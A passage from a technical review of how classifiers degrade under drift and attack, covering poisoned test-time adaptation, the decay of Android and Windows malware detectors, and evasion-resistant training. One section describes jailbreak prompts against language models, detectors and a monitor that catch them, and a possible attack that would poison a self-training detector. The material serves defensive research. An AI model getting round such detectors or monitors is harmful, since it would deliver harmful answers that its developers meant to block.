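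Tent and CoTTA seem about equally vulnerable in Iftee and colleagues' experiments. During the attack, sharing updates lowered the honest devices' accuracy by 12 points with Tent and 11 with CoTTA. Iftee and colleagues conclude that CoTTA is more vulnerable because it updates more of the network. But with CoTTA, the honest devices' accuracy was about 4.5 points lower in the attack experiment even when no updates were shared, and an attack on another device can't explain that difference.

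Three other ways of combining updates gave almost the same results as simple averaging. They were designed to handle devices with different data, not to exclude attackers. Keeping the updates local would have prevented nearly all the damage with little or no loss of accuracy. Without an attack, Tent was 68.6% accurate with local updates and 68.1% with shared ones. Sharing may be more useful when each device has few images or when several devices meet the same shift at different times.

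Under attack, average accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100-C images also fell from 63.5% to 47.0% when the batch size was reduced from 200 to 10. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to each poisoned image having more influence on an update. But small batches give noisier statistics even without an attack, and devices also shared updates in 1,500 rounds instead of 75, so the cause is uncertain.

### When the attacker alters every image

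Koziak and Guo studied a case that combines evasion with harmful updates. The attacker alters the images that the model has to classify, and the model also adapts to them. The attacker has no access to the deployed model and designs the changes on a substitute. The table gives average accuracy on PACS:

| Method | No attack | Every image attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no adaptation | 80.1% | 37.6% |
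| Adversarially trained network, no adaptation | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 27.8% |
| Tent with MedBN | 83.8% | 25.0% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.5% | 79.8% |

Tent scored 5 points higher than the ordinary network on unattacked images and 10 points lower on attacked ones. MedBN did not help, because its median reflects unattacked images only when they make up most of the batch, and these batches consisted of attacked images.

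SAFER, Koziak and Guo's own defence, makes four altered copies of each image, using operations such as blurring that weaken small adversarial changes. It then compares the network's internal features for the original and the copies, discards the least consistent version and averages the predictions for the rest. Tent learns from this average instead of a single prediction.

Compressing each image as a JPEG achieved most of the improvement, raising Tent's accuracy under attack by 48 points. SAFER, which processes five versions of each image, added another 4. SAFER also reduces accuracy more on some natural shifts. On OfficeHome, a collection of images of household objects, it lowered Tent's accuracy without an attack from 56.4% to 51.2% for artistic images and from 73.4% to 68.6% for photographs. An attack designed specifically against SAFER defeated it, so the results under attack apply only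 to attackers who don't know about the defence or can't adapt to it.

### The cost of learning quickly

An adaptive model cannot distinguish natural drift from an attack using unlabelled inputs alone, so slowing its response to an attacker usually slows its response to drift as well. One method Park and colleagues tested keeps 80% of the previous mean and takes 20% from the new batch. It lowered the success rate of a targeted attack on one ImageNet-C batch from 97.8% to 11.0%, but after a sudden natural shift, the mean needs four batches to move more than halfway to its new value.

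An attacker can also shift the mean gradually over many batches. If the malicious images keep pushing it towards the same value, it covers 89% of the distance after ten batches. In Park and colleagues' tests of general damage on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate on honest images with this method was 21.7% when the attacker poisoned one batch and 28.8% when the attacker poisoned every batch.

When a deployed model updates on inputs from several users together, one user can affect the predictions another receives. Adapting a separate copy for each user, or handling each input alone, prevents this, but Wu and colleagues note that methods which handle each input alone usually perform worse under natural shift. Networks that normalize each input separately, as most transformers do, avoid the attack on batch statistics, but an attacker can still influence other users' predictions through shared weight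 updates.

The attacker's share of the traffic matters just as much. An attacker could plausibly supply half of every batch at a small service or during a quiet hour, but this is much less plausible at a large service that mixes many users' inputs at random. None of these experiments measured the share that a real attacker could obtain.

The corrupted-image benchmarks also make adaptation look easier than it may be in practice. Noise and fog change how an image looks but not its correct label, so a model can often recover by rescaling its features. In a pure concept shift, the correct labels change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, so unlabelled data can't reveal the change. A model that keeps training on its own confident predictions under the old rule could make its errors harder to correct. The image experiments show a real weakness, but they can't be used to predict how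 much adaptation would help or how often attacks would succeed in fraud or malware detection, where opponents change their inputs and the share of malicious cases varies.

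## Time-ordered records: how fast malware and jailbreak detectors decay

Collections of dated files or prompts contain the changes that real attackers and ordinary software developers made over months or years, whereas in most of the image experiments researchers designed both the shift and the attack. In one collection, a malware detector that was never retrained missed 2% of malware at first and about half within three years. A detector of harmful chatbot prompts decayed much more slowly and could mostly keep itself up to date. The measured rate of decay also depends on how researchers choose, date and label the data.

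### Why tests must follow the calendar

Researchers often test a classifier by cross-validation. They divide the data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth and repeat until every part has been the test set. For malware, this trains the classifier on data it would not have had when deployed. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so a random split puts members of nearly every family into the training data, including families that first appeared after the classifier would have been deployed.

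*TESSERACT* measured the effect by testing two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features such as an app's permissions, and MaMaDroid models how an app's functions call each other. The table gives their F1 scores. In each row, the training and test sets contain the same share of malware.

| | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
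| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row looks excellent, but when 90% of apps are malware, flagging every app gives an F1 score of 0.95.

*TESSERACT* therefore sets three rules for a realistic test. All training files must be older than all test files. Harmless and malicious files must come from the same periods, or a classifier can separate them by age, for example by checking for functions that Android added after the malware was written. The share of malware in the test data must match the share found in practice, which *TESSERACT* estimated at about 10% for Android apps.

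### Area under time

A single score for a two-year test does not show when the detector failed. *TESSERACT* calculates the score for each month and summarizes the results as the area under time:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of [ f(k) + f(k + 1) ] / 2

Here f(k) is the score in test period k, and N is the number of periods. If the F1 scores in three successive periods are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the averages of neighbouring periods are 0.8 and 0.6, and AUT is their mean, 0.7.

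AUT measures average performance rather than decay, so a detector that scores 0.7 throughout has the same AUT as one that improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.9. Over 24 months, a neural network using DREBIN's features had an AUT of 0.64, compared with DREBIN's 0.58, but DREBIN did better in the first few months. An engineer who can retrain every few months might reasonably choose DREBIN despite its lower AUT.

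### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. They trained four types of classifier on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing, and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees that had the highest F1 score on the held-back months:

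| | Held-back months, 2013–14 | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 97.5% | 59.5% | 47.2% |
| Malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| Harmless apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

The decline was uneven. F1 scores fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, partly recovered between 2019 and 2022, and fell again from 2023 to 2024. An outdated detector can therefore improve for a while without an update, and the rate of decay over two years does not reliably predict the rate over the next two.

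Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps but found too little malware in 2017 and from 2023 onwards. Both sharp falls in F1 occurred in those years, so prior shift (here, the smaller share of malware) explains some of the decline, but only a small part. Even on a balanced test set, a detector that misses 64.1% of malware and flags 1.3% of harmless apps would have an F1 score of about 52%.

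LightGBM decayed less on APIGraph, an older collection. Trained on apps from 2012, it had an F1 score of 86.0% in 2013 and 66.8% in 2014, and averaged 68.2% from 2015 to 2018.

### How the choice of data changes the measured decay

Detectors can score differently on two collections even when both follow all of *TESSERACT*'s rules. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on data from 2014 to 2018, drawn from APIGraph and from the collection used to test Transcendent. Every detector scored consistently higher on APIGraph. They then examined several choices that could explain the difference.

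The labelling threshold affects a detector's measured performance over time. Most malware labels come from VirusTotal, which scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. Researchers usually call a file harmless if no product flags it and malicious if enough products do, and discard the files in between. APIGraph required 15 products to flag a file, which removes much of the malware that is hard to recognize. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt the collection with lower thresholds, the AUT of a detector called HCC over the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.79 with a threshold of four and to 0.68 with a threshold of two.

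Results also depend on the training year. On the Transcendent collection, the MalScan detector had an AUT of 0.53 in the year after training on 2016 and 0.83 in the year after training on 2017. It did worse than DREBIN in three of the four years tested and better in the fourth, so a test on only one year could have favored either detector. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several training years.

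A detector can also learn to recognize where an app came from. When both training and test apps came from Google Play, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.78, but this fell to 0.27 on apps from other stores. When all the harmless apps came from Google Play and all the malware from elsewhere, the score rose to 0.90. Swapping the sources in the test data then reduced it to 0.08, because the detector had used an app's origin as a spurious feature. Nearly all of APIGraph's harmless apps come from Google Play and most of its malware does not, so detectors' high and stable scores on it may partly reflect this difference.

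The dates themselves can be unreliable. *TESSERACT* used the date stored in an app's code file, but attackers can change this date, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Old malware also returns to circulation years after it was written. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend using the date an app reached the store, which is closer to when a detector would have encountered it.

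Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 earlier Android datasets and found that 40 violated at least three of their five recommendations. They followed these recommendations to build Hypercube, a collection of Google Play apps in which 10% are malware and an app counts as malware if at least two antivirus products flag it. *More Is Never Less* (2026) calls Hypercube the least biased public dataset for Android malware detection that its authors know of.

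### What retraining achieves with a limited number of labels

In *TESSERACT*'s experiments, a few labels went a long way. DREBIN retrained every month, using active learning to choose which apps to label:

| Labels over two years | AUT |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 |
| 709 | 0.71 |
| 3,589 | 0.78 |
| 7,189 | 0.80 |
| 71,988 (every app) | 0.82 |

About 30 labels a month thus gave more than half the benefit of labelling everything.

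Retraining was much less effective on Hypercube. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, trained ten detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly by active learning and tested them from July 2022 to December 2024. They also ran up to five of the detectors on older collections. The table gives the highest average F1 score for each monthly label budget:

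| Collection | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 400 labels | Trend in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 33.1% | 36.0% | 40.2% | 43.5% | Falling for every detector |
| AndroZoo | 75.1% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 84.5% | Rising for most |
| Transcendent | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.5% | 89.9% | Flat or falling slightly |
| APIGraph | 89.7% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 92.9% | Nearly flat |

On Hypercube, using eight times as many labels, 400 a month, raised the best score by about ten points. This gain is approximate because the 400-label runs were separate from the others. Each detector still lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 per month, even though the labels covered a growing share of new apps. That share rose from 7% to 24% over the test period because the number of new apps fell from about 5,600 a month to 1,700.

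Active learning depends on a detector being uncertain when it is wrong, and on Hypercube it often was not. The 400 most uncertain apps contained 17% to 31% of a month's errors, depending on the method, while 400 apps chosen at random would have contained about 12%. CADE's errors were concentrated among files that looked typical of the training data, although CADE is built on the assumption that errors are concentrated among atypical files.

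A detector's confidence can also become less reliable while its F1 score improves. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, the neural network DeepDrebin improved its F1 score by 1.8 points a month. Over the same period, the chance that it was less certain about a randomly chosen error than about a correct prediction fell from 76% to 46%, slightly worse than chance. An engineer who monitored only the F1 score would have missed that the detector was getting worse at choosing files for analysts.

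These tests also assume that every requested label is correct and arrives immediately, so they probably overstate the benefit of retraining. The extended version of *TESSERACT* warns that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

### Malware that every antivirus product missed

Few datasets record which files evaded a defence. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, collected over 64 weeks from September 2023. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing. Every week has the same number of files of each format, half of them malicious, so prior shift cannot cause the F1 score to change from week to week.

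Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal detected at first. When VirusTotal scanned them again a month or more later, at least five products with no known ties to one another flagged each file. Researchers can use these files to test a detector on malware that got past other defences. The collection does not record whether a file escaped detection because its author disguised it or because it was new.

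Such a set is useful because ordinary averages barely reflect new threats. Seventy-five of the malware families with at least ten files in the test period were absent from the training data, but their 2,709 files made up less than 1% of the malicious test files. A detector could miss all of these files and lose less than one percentage point of recall.

The most successful malware may still be missing or, worse, mislabelled. *EMBER2024* counts a file as harmless if no antivirus product flags it, even on the later scan. If the file is actually malicious, the benchmark scores a detection as a false alarm and a miss as a correct answer. Any dataset labelled using antivirus products can have this problem, which makes detectors look more robust against skilled attackers than they are.

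### Ten months of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how well a separate detector recognizes such prompts as they change. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated from February to December 2023. Each jailbreak was general-purpose, meaning a user could combine its text with many different harmful requests.

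A detector trained on the first month of data and never retrained initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. Nine months later it missed 5.5%. The malware detectors' performance fell much more, but a service with many users could still let through many harmful requests at this rate.

The record is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 texts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues sampled ten texts a day, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing support, and paired each with a different harmful request. The texts and votes are real, but the daily mix is an estimate of what people used. Each text appears about 40 times on average, so a detector that learns to recognize it once can catch many later jailbreaks that reuse it.

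### Why the detector could train itself

Piet and colleagues kept the detector up to date by self-training. After the first month, for which people supplied the labels, the detector repeated three steps each week:

1. Classify the week's prompts as jailbreaks or benign.
2. Add them to the training data, treating these predictions as correct labels.
3. Retrain on all the data so far.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the test period and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. A detector retrained every week on correct human labels for every prompt also missed 0.3%.

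This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Suppose each prompt has a position on a line, and a detector recognizes any jailbreak within one unit of those in its training data. If jailbreaks move by 0.1 units a week, a fixed detector starts to miss them after ten weeks. A self-trained detector labels each week's jailbreaks correctly because they are only 0.1 units from last week's, so its range moves with them. But if the jailbreaks suddenly move two units, the detector labels the new ones as benign and trains on that mistake.

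Self-training also needs a good start. When people labelled only the first week instead of the first month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the share of jailbreaks it caught at 0.3%:

| Time between updates | Fixed detector | Self-trained | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One month | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
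| Two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With updates every month or two, self-training was almost useless, while human labels still worked well.

Retraining only on the most uncertain prompts also made the detector worse. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when retrained on all the new data, 97.8% when retrained on the most uncertain half and 96.8% when retrained on the most uncertain tenth. The fixed detector caught 98.0%. Uncertain inputs help in active learning because a person corrects the mistakes, but in self-training their labels are the most likely to be wrong. Piet and colleagues ran these variations only once, and the fixed detector's score varied by about two points between repeated runs of the main experiment, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

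A real service would also have a much lower share of jailbreaks than this dataset, where they make up a sixth of the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about as many false alarms as correct detections. Around half the prompts that the detector labeled as jailbreaks and then trained on would be harmless. The experiment does not show whether self-training would still work with labels this inaccurate.

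### Detecting jailbreaks by their effect

Piet and colleagues added a monitor to catch sudden changes without labelled jailbreaks. It examines only prompts that drew a harmful answer. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt, and the monitor replaces that request with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. Changes in wording affect this test less because it measures the prompt's effect on the model's answers.

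At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer, fewer than the self-trained detector. But it did better than that detector on attacks unlike any in the training data. Piet and colleagues tested both on AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that search for jailbreaks automatically. Among prompts that drew a harmful answer, the monitor caught 51% of AutoDAN's and 79% of GCG's, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

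The monitor takes too much compute to run in full on every prompt, and it acts only after the language model has produced an answer. It is mainly useful for finding new kinds of jailbreak that analysts can add to the detector's training data. Using it to relabel everything the self-trained detector had passed as benign raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9%, but also raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

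### How much of the decay is adversarial

In *LAMDA*, detectors missed more malware but did not flag more harmless apps. This could happen if only malware authors had changed their behaviour, but there are other possible causes. For example, if all developers gradually stopped using the functions that a detector associates with malware, the detector would flag fewer apps of both kinds. Consistent with this, the share of harmless apps that LightGBM flagged fell by half.

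These detectors were not deployed when the malware was written. Malware authors may have been responding to commercial antivirus products and app store checks, so the records show how a detector decays when attackers are not targeting it. *TESSERACT* describes adversarial attack as an artificial worst case of drift. A deployed detector that attackers could probe might therefore decay faster than its test on historical data suggests.

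The jailbreak study also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it. People revised their jailbreaks to get past the language models' own training, and the detector's decay was a side effect. An attacker who knew about the weekly retraining could try to submit prompts that the detector would wrongly learn to treat as benign, but Piet and colleagues did not test this.

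Both kinds of record also leave out concept shift. Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, and *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) makes the same assumption about malware. The assumption about prompts would fail if a chatbot provider changed which requests it refuses.

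## Experiments that test drift and evasion together

Several studies from 2026 test malware detectors on months of files in date order, update them as a defender would, and attack the updated detectors. In the largest study, monthly retraining on new labels almost doubled the detectors' average F1 score but left them nearly defenceless against disguised malware. Adversarial training had the opposite effect. Combining the two every month improved both F1 and resistance to disguised malware, though the attackers in that test never changed their methods.

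### Training detectors against an automated attacker

McFadden and colleagues also used their automated attacker, which disguises Android malware with code fragments from harmless apps, to harden detectors. For this purpose they gave the attacker full access to the detector and rewarded it after each fragment according to how far the malware score fell. Hardening took 15 rounds of three steps:

1. Train a new attacker against the current detector.
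2. Collect every disguised file that fooled the detector during that training.
3. Add these files to the detector's training data, labelled as malware, and retrain it.

The detector gets harder to fool with each round, so the same amount of attacker training produces fewer successes. When the amount of training was fixed, the supply of new files collapsed after five rounds. McFadden and colleagues maintained the supply by doubling the attacker's training every five rounds.

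They then trained fresh white-box attackers against the hardened detectors and tested them on malware from the next two years. These attackers succeeded 9.9% of the time, while APG, an older attack that always adds whichever fragment lowers the detector's score most, succeeded 16.3% of the time. Against detectors hardened with APG's files instead, the new attackers succeeded 62.4% of the time and APG 35.6%. APG always follows the same greedy rule, so a detector trained on its files learns to block little else. An attacker that is still learning tries many sequences of additions, including poor ones, which gives the detector more varied files to learn from.

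Hardening lowered the average F1 score in the first month after training from 80.4% to 74.8%, but raised the three-year average from 26.7% to 29.5%, with gains for four of the seven detectors. The clearest case is SecSVM, a linear classifier designed to resist evasion. Its first-month score fell from 78.7% to 60.8%, while its three-year average rose from 24.7% to 32.2%. A defender who tested only the first month would have rejected the version that performed better over three years. Adversarial training therefore helped a little against natural drift here, but not nearly enough to replace new labels.

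### Five ways to maintain a detector

The main experiment compared five regimes for all seven detectors. McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022 in the Hypercube collection and evaluated them through the end of 2024. Under active learning, each detector received labels every month for the 400 apps it classified with the least certainty. Robust active learning, which they proposed, adds one round of hardening each month on that month's malware and includes the resulting disguised files in the update. The table gives averages over time (AUT) for the F1 score and attack success.

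| Regime | F1 score | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, no updating | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Three years of updates with new labels barely reduced the attackers' success. The detectors learned to recognize new malware, but the transplanted fragments still looked harmless to them. Robust active learning scored less than one F1 point below ordinary active learning, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, an F1 score of about 50% is weak, and the attack success rates cover only malware that the detectors would have caught if it had not been disguised.

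### Why ordinary updates erode robustness

When adversarial training was followed by ordinary active learning, the attack success rate rose from almost zero to about 20%. The monthly updates contained no disguised files, so they didn't train the detector to keep discounting the fragments that attackers use, and they pushed it somewhat towards treating those fragments as signs of a benign file again.

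Suppose, for example, that a code fragment occurs in 20% of harmless apps and 2% of malware. A detector that combines evidence like the naive Bayes spam filter described earlier will divide the odds of malware by ten whenever it finds the fragment. A file with odds of 50 to 1 then needs two such fragments to pass as harmless.

The defender has 100 malware files and adds a disguised copy of each, containing the fragment. The fragment now occurs in 102 of 200 malware files, or 51%, and no longer suggests that an app is harmless. Over the next year, updates bring in 800 new malware files without disguised copies. The fragment's share falls to 118 of 1,000, or 11.8%, which is below its share among harmless apps. Each fragment now cuts the odds that a file is malware by 41%, and eight similar fragments are enough to disguise the attacker's file. If the defender also adds a disguised copy of every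 new file, the share stays at 51% and the fragments remain useless to the attacker.

Real detectors combine features in more complicated ways, but the same pressure applies to any model that learns from correlations. New harmless apps continue to contain the fragments that attackers borrow, while most genuine malware does not.

### Attackers who retrain

All the attackers in the five-regime test used fixed strategies, which they learned on data from the original training period without practising on an updated detector. "White-box" therefore describes only how they learned and doesn't imply that they knew anything about the detector they faced two years later.

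This matters a great deal for the lowest figures in the table. The fixed white-box attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time against detectors with adversarial training, while attackers trained afresh against such detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. The two tests cover slightly different periods, but that can hardly explain a hundredfold gap. The 0.6% for robust active learning probably also understates what an attacker who retrained every month could achieve. It is hard to guess by how much, because robust active learning repeats the hardening every month but runs only one round each time.

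Attackers may not need to retrain often when defenders don't harden their detectors. In a separate test, the black-box attacker practised on a substitute model trained on apps from a different year than the target's. Its success rate was 96.6%, the same as when the years matched. The attacker's techniques for disguising malware went out of date much more slowly than the detectors did.

### Attackers who gain new material

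McFadden and colleagues also tested what happens when S, the set of changes an attacker may make, grows after adversarial training. They call this capability drift. They hardened the detectors using only half of the available code fragments, then gave the attackers the other half, a tenth of the whole collection at a time.

The white-box attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time with the original half of the collection and 91.3% with the full collection. Against detectors hardened with APG, the success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%, so the better hardening method's advantage over APG shrank from 40.8 percentage points to 4.8.

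Image models also lose protection against unforeseen kinds of attack, but here only the fragments were new. They came from the same collection as the ones in training, and the attacker transplanted them in the same way. The detectors had apparently learned to flag particular fragments rather than borrowed code in general. A defender who found the new fragments could include them in the next round of hardening. McFadden and colleagues recommend such continual updates but tested capability drift without them, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a defender could recover.

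### Attack success on later malware

The black-box attacker did better on malware that was newer than the detector's training data. McFadden and colleagues attacked only files that every detector caught in their original form, so this result doesn't count malware the detectors had already stopped recognizing. Those misses appear separately in the second column below. The last column is a rough estimate that multiplies the share of malware caught by the share of attacks that failed.

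| Malware compared with training data | Missed without disguise | Attack success on malware all detectors caught | Caught despite disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 35.6% | 70.0% | 19% |
| One year later | 63.8% | 78.7% | 8% |
| Two years later | 86.6% | 89.4% | 1.4% |
| Three years later | 95.0% | 95.4% | 0.2% |

The miss rates are for detectors trained on 2021 data, while most of the success rates also include detectors trained on 2022 data. Malware caught by only some detectors is also probably easier to disguise than malware caught by all of them, but the estimate treats the two as equally easy, so the last column is probably too optimistic.

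With drift, the detectors therefore caught less malware, and the malware they still caught was easier to disguise. It may have been easier to disguise because newer malware shares fewer features with the training data, so the detectors flag it by a smaller margin and a few harmless fragments are enough to change the decision. But the files also differ from row to row. By the third year, the attack covers only the few percent of malware that seven outdated detectors all still recognize, and these files may be unusual in other ways.

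A stricter labelling rule can also make detectors look more resistant to drift but less resistant to attack. When McFadden and colleagues raised the minimum number of antivirus products that had to flag an app for it to count as malware from two to four, the share of the next year's malware that detectors missed fell from 63.8% to 46.9%, but attack success rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They suggest that the cleaner labels also gave the attacker a better substitute model to practise on.

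### A detector that aligns old and new files

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies an alternative to active learning for keeping up with drift. Its subject is AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that learns to represent old and new files in the same way. The name is short for adversarial domain adaptation, but "adversarial" here refers to two parts of the model being trained against each other, not to attackers.

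AdvDA has three parts. A generator turns each file into a list of features, a classifier labels the file from those features, and a discriminator tries to tell from the same features whether the file is old or new. The generator and classifier minimize

loss on old files + λ₁ × loss on the few labelled new files + λ₂ × Ω

where Ω is the negative of the discriminator's lowest achievable loss. If the discriminator can separate old from new files perfectly, Ω is 0. If it can only guess, its loss is 0.69 on each group and Ω is −1.39. Lowering Ω therefore pushes the generator to drop features that reveal a file's age. What the classifier learned from thousands of old files should then also work on new ones. Li, Akil and Bertino set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 0.02.

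Their old files came from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, they trained the detector on the old files plus 500 randomly chosen labelled files from that month, then tested it on the next month's malware. Between 27% and 50% of the malware families in a month had not appeared in the month before.

The experiments used two attacks. AdvDA takes each program as an image, and the feature-level attack, which has full access to the model, changes every pixel by up to 2/255 or up to 8/255 of the pixel range. A malware author can't be sure of building a working program that matches the altered image, so this attack is more a test of the model than a simulation of a real attacker. The file-level attack, MalGuise, alters the program itself while preserving what it does, and needs only the detector's score for each attempt.

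### Five defences and what they cost

Each of the five defences starts from a trained AdvDA detector and continues training it with the same objective, but replaces the clean new files with attacked versions. The defences differ in the type of attack and in whether they also replace the old files. In the table, the feature-level defences were trained with the smaller pixel changes, and detection rates are averages over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

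| Attack used in training | Old files | Success of small feature attack | Success of large feature attack | Success of file attack | Malware detected, no attack | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Feature-level | Clean | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| Feature-level | Attacked to cause errors | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
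| Feature-level | Attacked to change the prediction | 3.7% | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| File-level | Clean | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| File-level | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

To resist the feature-level attack, the detector had to be trained on attacked versions of the old files. Most of the training data are old, so attacking only the 500 new files gives the detector few adversarial examples to learn from. Robustness learned from the old files carried over to new ones, presumably because changes to pixels work in much the same way on any image.

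The protection was still narrow, because the attack success rate returned to at least 76% when the attacker made changes four times as large as those in training. Training on the larger changes lowered that rate to 12.1% at best, but the detection rate without an attack then fell to 57.5%.

Against the file-level attack, altering the old files lowered attack success by only another two points, while it cut detection by more than half and made each update 77 times as slow as training without a defence. Li, Akil and Bertino explain that MalGuise tailors its changes to each file, so the detector learns little about new files from altered old ones. Some of the lost detection may also be because the altered files replaced the clean old malware in training, whereas McFadden and colleagues' procedure added altered files to the clean malware.

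Altering the old files as well as the new ones gave the lowest attack success rate, but it would let through far more malware than no defence at all. Multiplying each detection rate by the share of attacks that fail gives a rough figure for the malware caught under the file-level attack. That figure is 61% with no defence, 66% when the defender altered only the new files, and 30% when the defender altered both.

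### Robustness to one attack did not carry over to the other

The file-level defences gave no protection against the feature-level attack, which still succeeded every time. The feature-level defences did not reliably help against the file-level attack, which succeeded between 10% and 15% of the time against them, compared with 13% against the undefended detector. One attack makes tiny changes everywhere and the other makes larger changes in a few places, and training against either gave no useful protection against the other.

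Li, Akil and Bertino propose running two detectors, each hardened against one of the attacks, and flagging a file if either of them does. An attacker would then have to fool both at once. They have not tested this proposal, and, as with combined drift detectors, the second detector would add false alarms.

The file-level results are also less certain than the feature-level ones, partly because they cover only five months. The undefended success rate of 12.9% had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across months, and the 5.1% rate had one of 3.1 points. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a different detector that reads a program's raw bytes, so the undefended rate is low here because of the detector, not because the attack is weak. Li, Akil and Bertino think this detector, an image network, may overlook small local changes.

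To compare the defences fairly, they attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught. One version caught so little that only 54 to 541 files remained per test. These were probably the most obvious malware, so attacks on ordinary malware could succeed more often. The harmless files had no dates, so the experiment treats harmless software as unchanging, contrary to *TESSERACT*'s rule that harmless and malicious files should come from the same periods.

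### How the two studies fit together

Both studies found that adapting to drift does almost nothing to stop white-box attacks. In both, the defences that worked used adversarially modified versions of recent malware.

McFadden and colleagues followed the same detectors through years of updates, so they could observe robustness declining. Li, Akil and Bertino returned to the same old data for each monthly update, so losses of robustness could not accumulate. However, they attacked each month's actual detector, while McFadden and colleagues kept the attackers fixed. An experiment that combined years of accumulated updates with an attacker who responds to every one would be a much harder test of robust active learning than either study.

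Robust active learning lowered the F1 score by less than a point, while the feature-level defences lowered AdvDA's detection rate by 1 to 13 points. This difference may be due more to the attacks than to the defences. Code transplantation changes a limited set of features, and a detector can learn to ignore many of them without losing much performance. The feature-level attack changes every pixel, which leaves the detector no feature it can safely rely on.

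### Detectors that added features cannot fool

Adversarial training fails when attackers find code fragments that the defender never trained against. Some researchers avoid this problem with monotone detectors, in which adding a feature can never lower the malware score. Adding code therefore cannot turn a detected file into an undetected one, even if the defender has never seen that code. This protection matters because malware authors can easily add harmless code to a program but risk breaking it if they remove anything.

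Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, tested a monotone detector on more than a million Windows programs. It caught 62% of later malware at a 1% false positive rate, about 13% less than an unrestricted detector. It caught less because harmless features can no longer lower a program's score. If a harmless program contains every feature of some malware, a monotone detector must score the harmless program at least as high, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the harmless program.

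*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proved that every detector that is fully robust under a given threat model amounts to a monotone detector applied to suitably processed features. A designer can still look for features with which the monotonicity restriction reduces detection performance less.

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro did this with a detector called MalSets. A text encoder and a small network turn each feature of an app, such as the name of a permission, into a list of non-negative numbers φ₁, φ₂ and so on. For an app with the set of features F, the score is

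score(F) = b + sum over j of wⱼ × (largest φⱼ of any feature in F), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

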